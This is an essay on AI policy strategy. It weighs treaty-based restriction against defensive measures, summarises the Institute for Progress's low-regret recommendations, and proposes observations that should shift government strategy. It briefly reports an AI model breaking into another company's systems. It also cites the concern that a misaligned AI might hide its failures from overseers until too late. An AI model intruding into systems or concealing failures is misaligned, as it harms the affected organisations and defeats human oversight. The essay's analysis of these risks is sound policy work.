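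Lawfare's host reported that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. He had lowered his estimate for racing ahead as fast as possible from 30% to 20%. Most of those ten percentage points must have gone to other plans, such as slowing down by only a few months. These are one man's judgements, but they suggest that a frightening incident raises the odds of modest measures more than those of an ambitious treaty.

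Kokotajlo thinks governments can cooperate closely without trusting each other. The US and the Soviet Union were close to enemies before the Second World War, yet their staffs worked together during it, even while Soviet spies were stealing American nuclear secrets. This precedent is encouraging, but Germany had invaded the Soviet Union by then, and no AI incident has yet given Washington and Beijing as obvious a threat.

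In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks the obstacle to a treaty is the bargain over relative power. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and the United States would probably refuse both. China would see a deal that kept America well ahead as containment. If Friedman is right, better inspection equipment can't produce a treaty by itself.

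Research on inspection tools could be worthwhile even if a deal is unlikely. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the US and Chinese governments will ever want a deal, and a 20% chance that inspection tools will be ready if they do. The chance of a working deal is then 3%. A research programme that raises the second figure to 70% raises the chance of a deal to 10.5%, even if the governments are no more willing to make one. Kokotajlo would also try to make them more willing. He told Lawfare that the US is more likely to get a deal with China if it has already started regulating its own companies, whereas China hawks want to wait until China agrees to do the same.

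Plan A can also be useful even if nobody adopts it. Astral Codex Ten suggests asking whether any politician's proposal, such as a ban on data centres or a retraining programme, would lead to as good an outcome as Plan A. This seems a fair test of ambition, though a more modest proposal may do more good if it is the one that passes.

### Twenty-three measures for an uncertain government

In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, tried to identify what the US should do before anyone settles these questions. Tim Fist and Saif Khan are at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and they wrote the list with five co-authors as a guest post on the blog Noahpinion. They were responding to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" frontier development. They aren't sure that slowing down would do more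 good than harm, so they looked for preparations that meet five criteria:

- The measure targets only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It is cheap or clearly beneficial even if AI never automates AI research.
- It doesn't put the more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
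- It doesn't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

The third criterion, which makes a measure low-regret in their sense, concerns whether the danger is real. A government that is unsure whether AI can be governed also has to ask whether the measure is worth taking both if restriction can hold and if it can't. The table shows how some of their recommendations fare on that test.

| Recommendation | If restriction can hold | If it can't | Low-regret? |
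|---|---|---|---|
| At least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Officials can set limits and check them | Officials can test new open models and warn defenders | Yes |
| $80 million a year for early detection of pathogens | Catches outbreaks that restriction doesn't prevent | Catches more of them | Yes |
| A three-year effort to find and patch flaws in open-source software | Defenders use the delay | Defenders start as early as they can | Yes |
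| Research on verifying how chips are used | A treaty becomes possible | Mostly wasted | Yes, while it is cheap |
| A highly secure data centre, at $37–50 million for a first version | Protects a restricted model from thieves | Protects a lead of some months | Probably |
| Tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment | Extend the American lead | Lost sales and a worse relationship with China | No |
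| Faster construction of data centres | More chips for inspectors to watch | More computing for defenders | Depends on the danger one fears |

Verification research is worth doing even when it is unclear whether AI can be governed, mainly because so little of it exists. Fist and colleagues say that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on it. They propose a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists to pay for prototypes and run competitions. In the most ambitious competition, each team would get a small cluster of AI chips and make mock agreements with the others, for example to run finished models but train no new ones. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement unnoticed or for proving that another team had broken one. A suitable cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is little for a government. Fist and colleagues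 admit that no competition can match what a hostile intelligence service would try.

They give a good reason to start on biology early. Attackers are held back mostly by a lack of knowledge, including the practical knowledge scientists pick up in a laboratory, and AI can increasingly supply it. Defenders are held back by a shortage of factories and equipment, which AI can't supply as easily. They recommend stockpiling respirators, keeping spare capacity to make vaccines and drugs, and testing ways to clean indoor air. All of these would also help against a natural pandemic.

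The chip controls are different because their value depends on restriction working. Fist and colleagues estimate that American companies have about ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones and a lead of about eight months. They think tighter controls, better protection of model weights and action against Chinese companies that train on the answers of American models could extend the lead to over two years, which would leave more time to build defences. But if the controls leak, as the present ones do, the US bears their drawbacks and gains little. If they work, they could make China less willing to sign the agreement that the verification research is meant to support, a point close to Friedman's. Fist and colleagues also concede that even a two-year lead would be fragile, because somebody could steal the leading model. Tighter controls may still be a good bet despite these risks.

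Even people who want to slow AI down disagree about whether to build data centres faster. Plan A allows it during the slowdown, whereas Scher and colleagues worry that inspectors would have to find every additional chip.

Support from people with opposite judgements is a better sign that a measure is low-regret. Fist and colleagues recommend transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government. So do Kapoor and Narayanan, who reject nonproliferation. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, would begin with transparency too.

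### Observations that should change the strategy

These measures would give a government enough to do for a few years, but they don't settle whether it should negotiate a treaty or stop relying on delay. The government could decide in advance which observations would change its mind. Fist and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write "if-then" commitments of this kind, in which a certain level of capability or risk triggers a stated response.

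How far an observation should move a government depends on how much more likely it is if restriction can hold than if it can't. Suppose a government starts at even odds and sees something three times as likely if restriction can hold. The odds become 3 to 1, which raises *p* to 75%, and in the original model the government should still mix. A second, independent observation of the same strength raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, and the government should put everything into restriction. Starting again from even odds, one equally strong observation against restriction lowers *p* to 25%, just far enough for defending alone to be best. Different losses would change these thresholds, but working them out beforehand makes it harder for officials to explain away an unwelcome result.

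The thresholds in the table are illustrative, and a government would have to adjust them to its own estimates of the losses.

| Observation | Shift | What the government would do |
|---|---|---|
| Open models trail closed ones by over 12 months on hacking, in two half-yearly tests in a row | Restriction | Extend limited releases of new models, since they now gain a useful amount of time |
| The same gap is under 3 months, twice in a row | Defence | Move money to repairs, backups and disconnecting old machines |
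| In a trial count, the US and China each declare a number of chips within 2% of the other's own estimate | Restriction | Start negotiating a limit on training |
| Either country refuses the count, or the numbers differ by over 10% | Defence | Stop planning around a treaty, but continue the verification research |
| Inspectors catch nine out of ten attempts to cheat in a contest against professional hackers | Restriction | Install the equipment in working data centres |
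| A developer with a few thousand chips matches the leading companies without copying them | Defence | Expect limits on large data centres to fail sooner |
| Somebody steals or publishes the weights of a leading model | Defence, for what that model can do | Lift restrictions on those abilities that no longer help, and protect the next model better |
| In a large trial, AI doubles the share of novices who complete the laboratory work for a pathogen | Both | Restrict biological help and speed up DNA screening |

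The first two rows use an existing measurement. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in July, and Fist and colleagues use about eight months for Chinese and open models in general. They therefore expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview by the end of 2026. If no open-weight model matches Mythos Preview at hacking by April 2027, the gap will have reached a year.

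The last row differs from the others because it is evidence about danger. It raises the estimated losses but is little help in judging whether a restriction would hold. Fist and colleagues suggest similar warning signs, such as an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. Such signs are a reason to do more, but on their own they aren't enough to decide how to divide the effort.

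People who fear a takeover by AI have a good reason not to rely on triggers. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo said that a capable, misaligned system might hide its failures until it was too late to correct them, so a government waiting for an alarming incident might never see one. Scher and colleagues would rather set a cautious limit beforehand and relax it if research showed that doing so was safe. For someone who accepts their estimate of the danger, the useful triggers are those for lifting a restriction, such as researchers solving alignment problems over several years.

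For other threats, the evidence a trigger requires should depend on how easily the government could reverse its response. Buying backup generators after a false alarm wastes some money at most, but if the government lifts a restriction and companies publish the weights of their best models, it can't undo the release. So one bad test result could be enough to increase spending on defence, but the government should have at least two before it ends a restriction, unless the capability is already available elsewhere.
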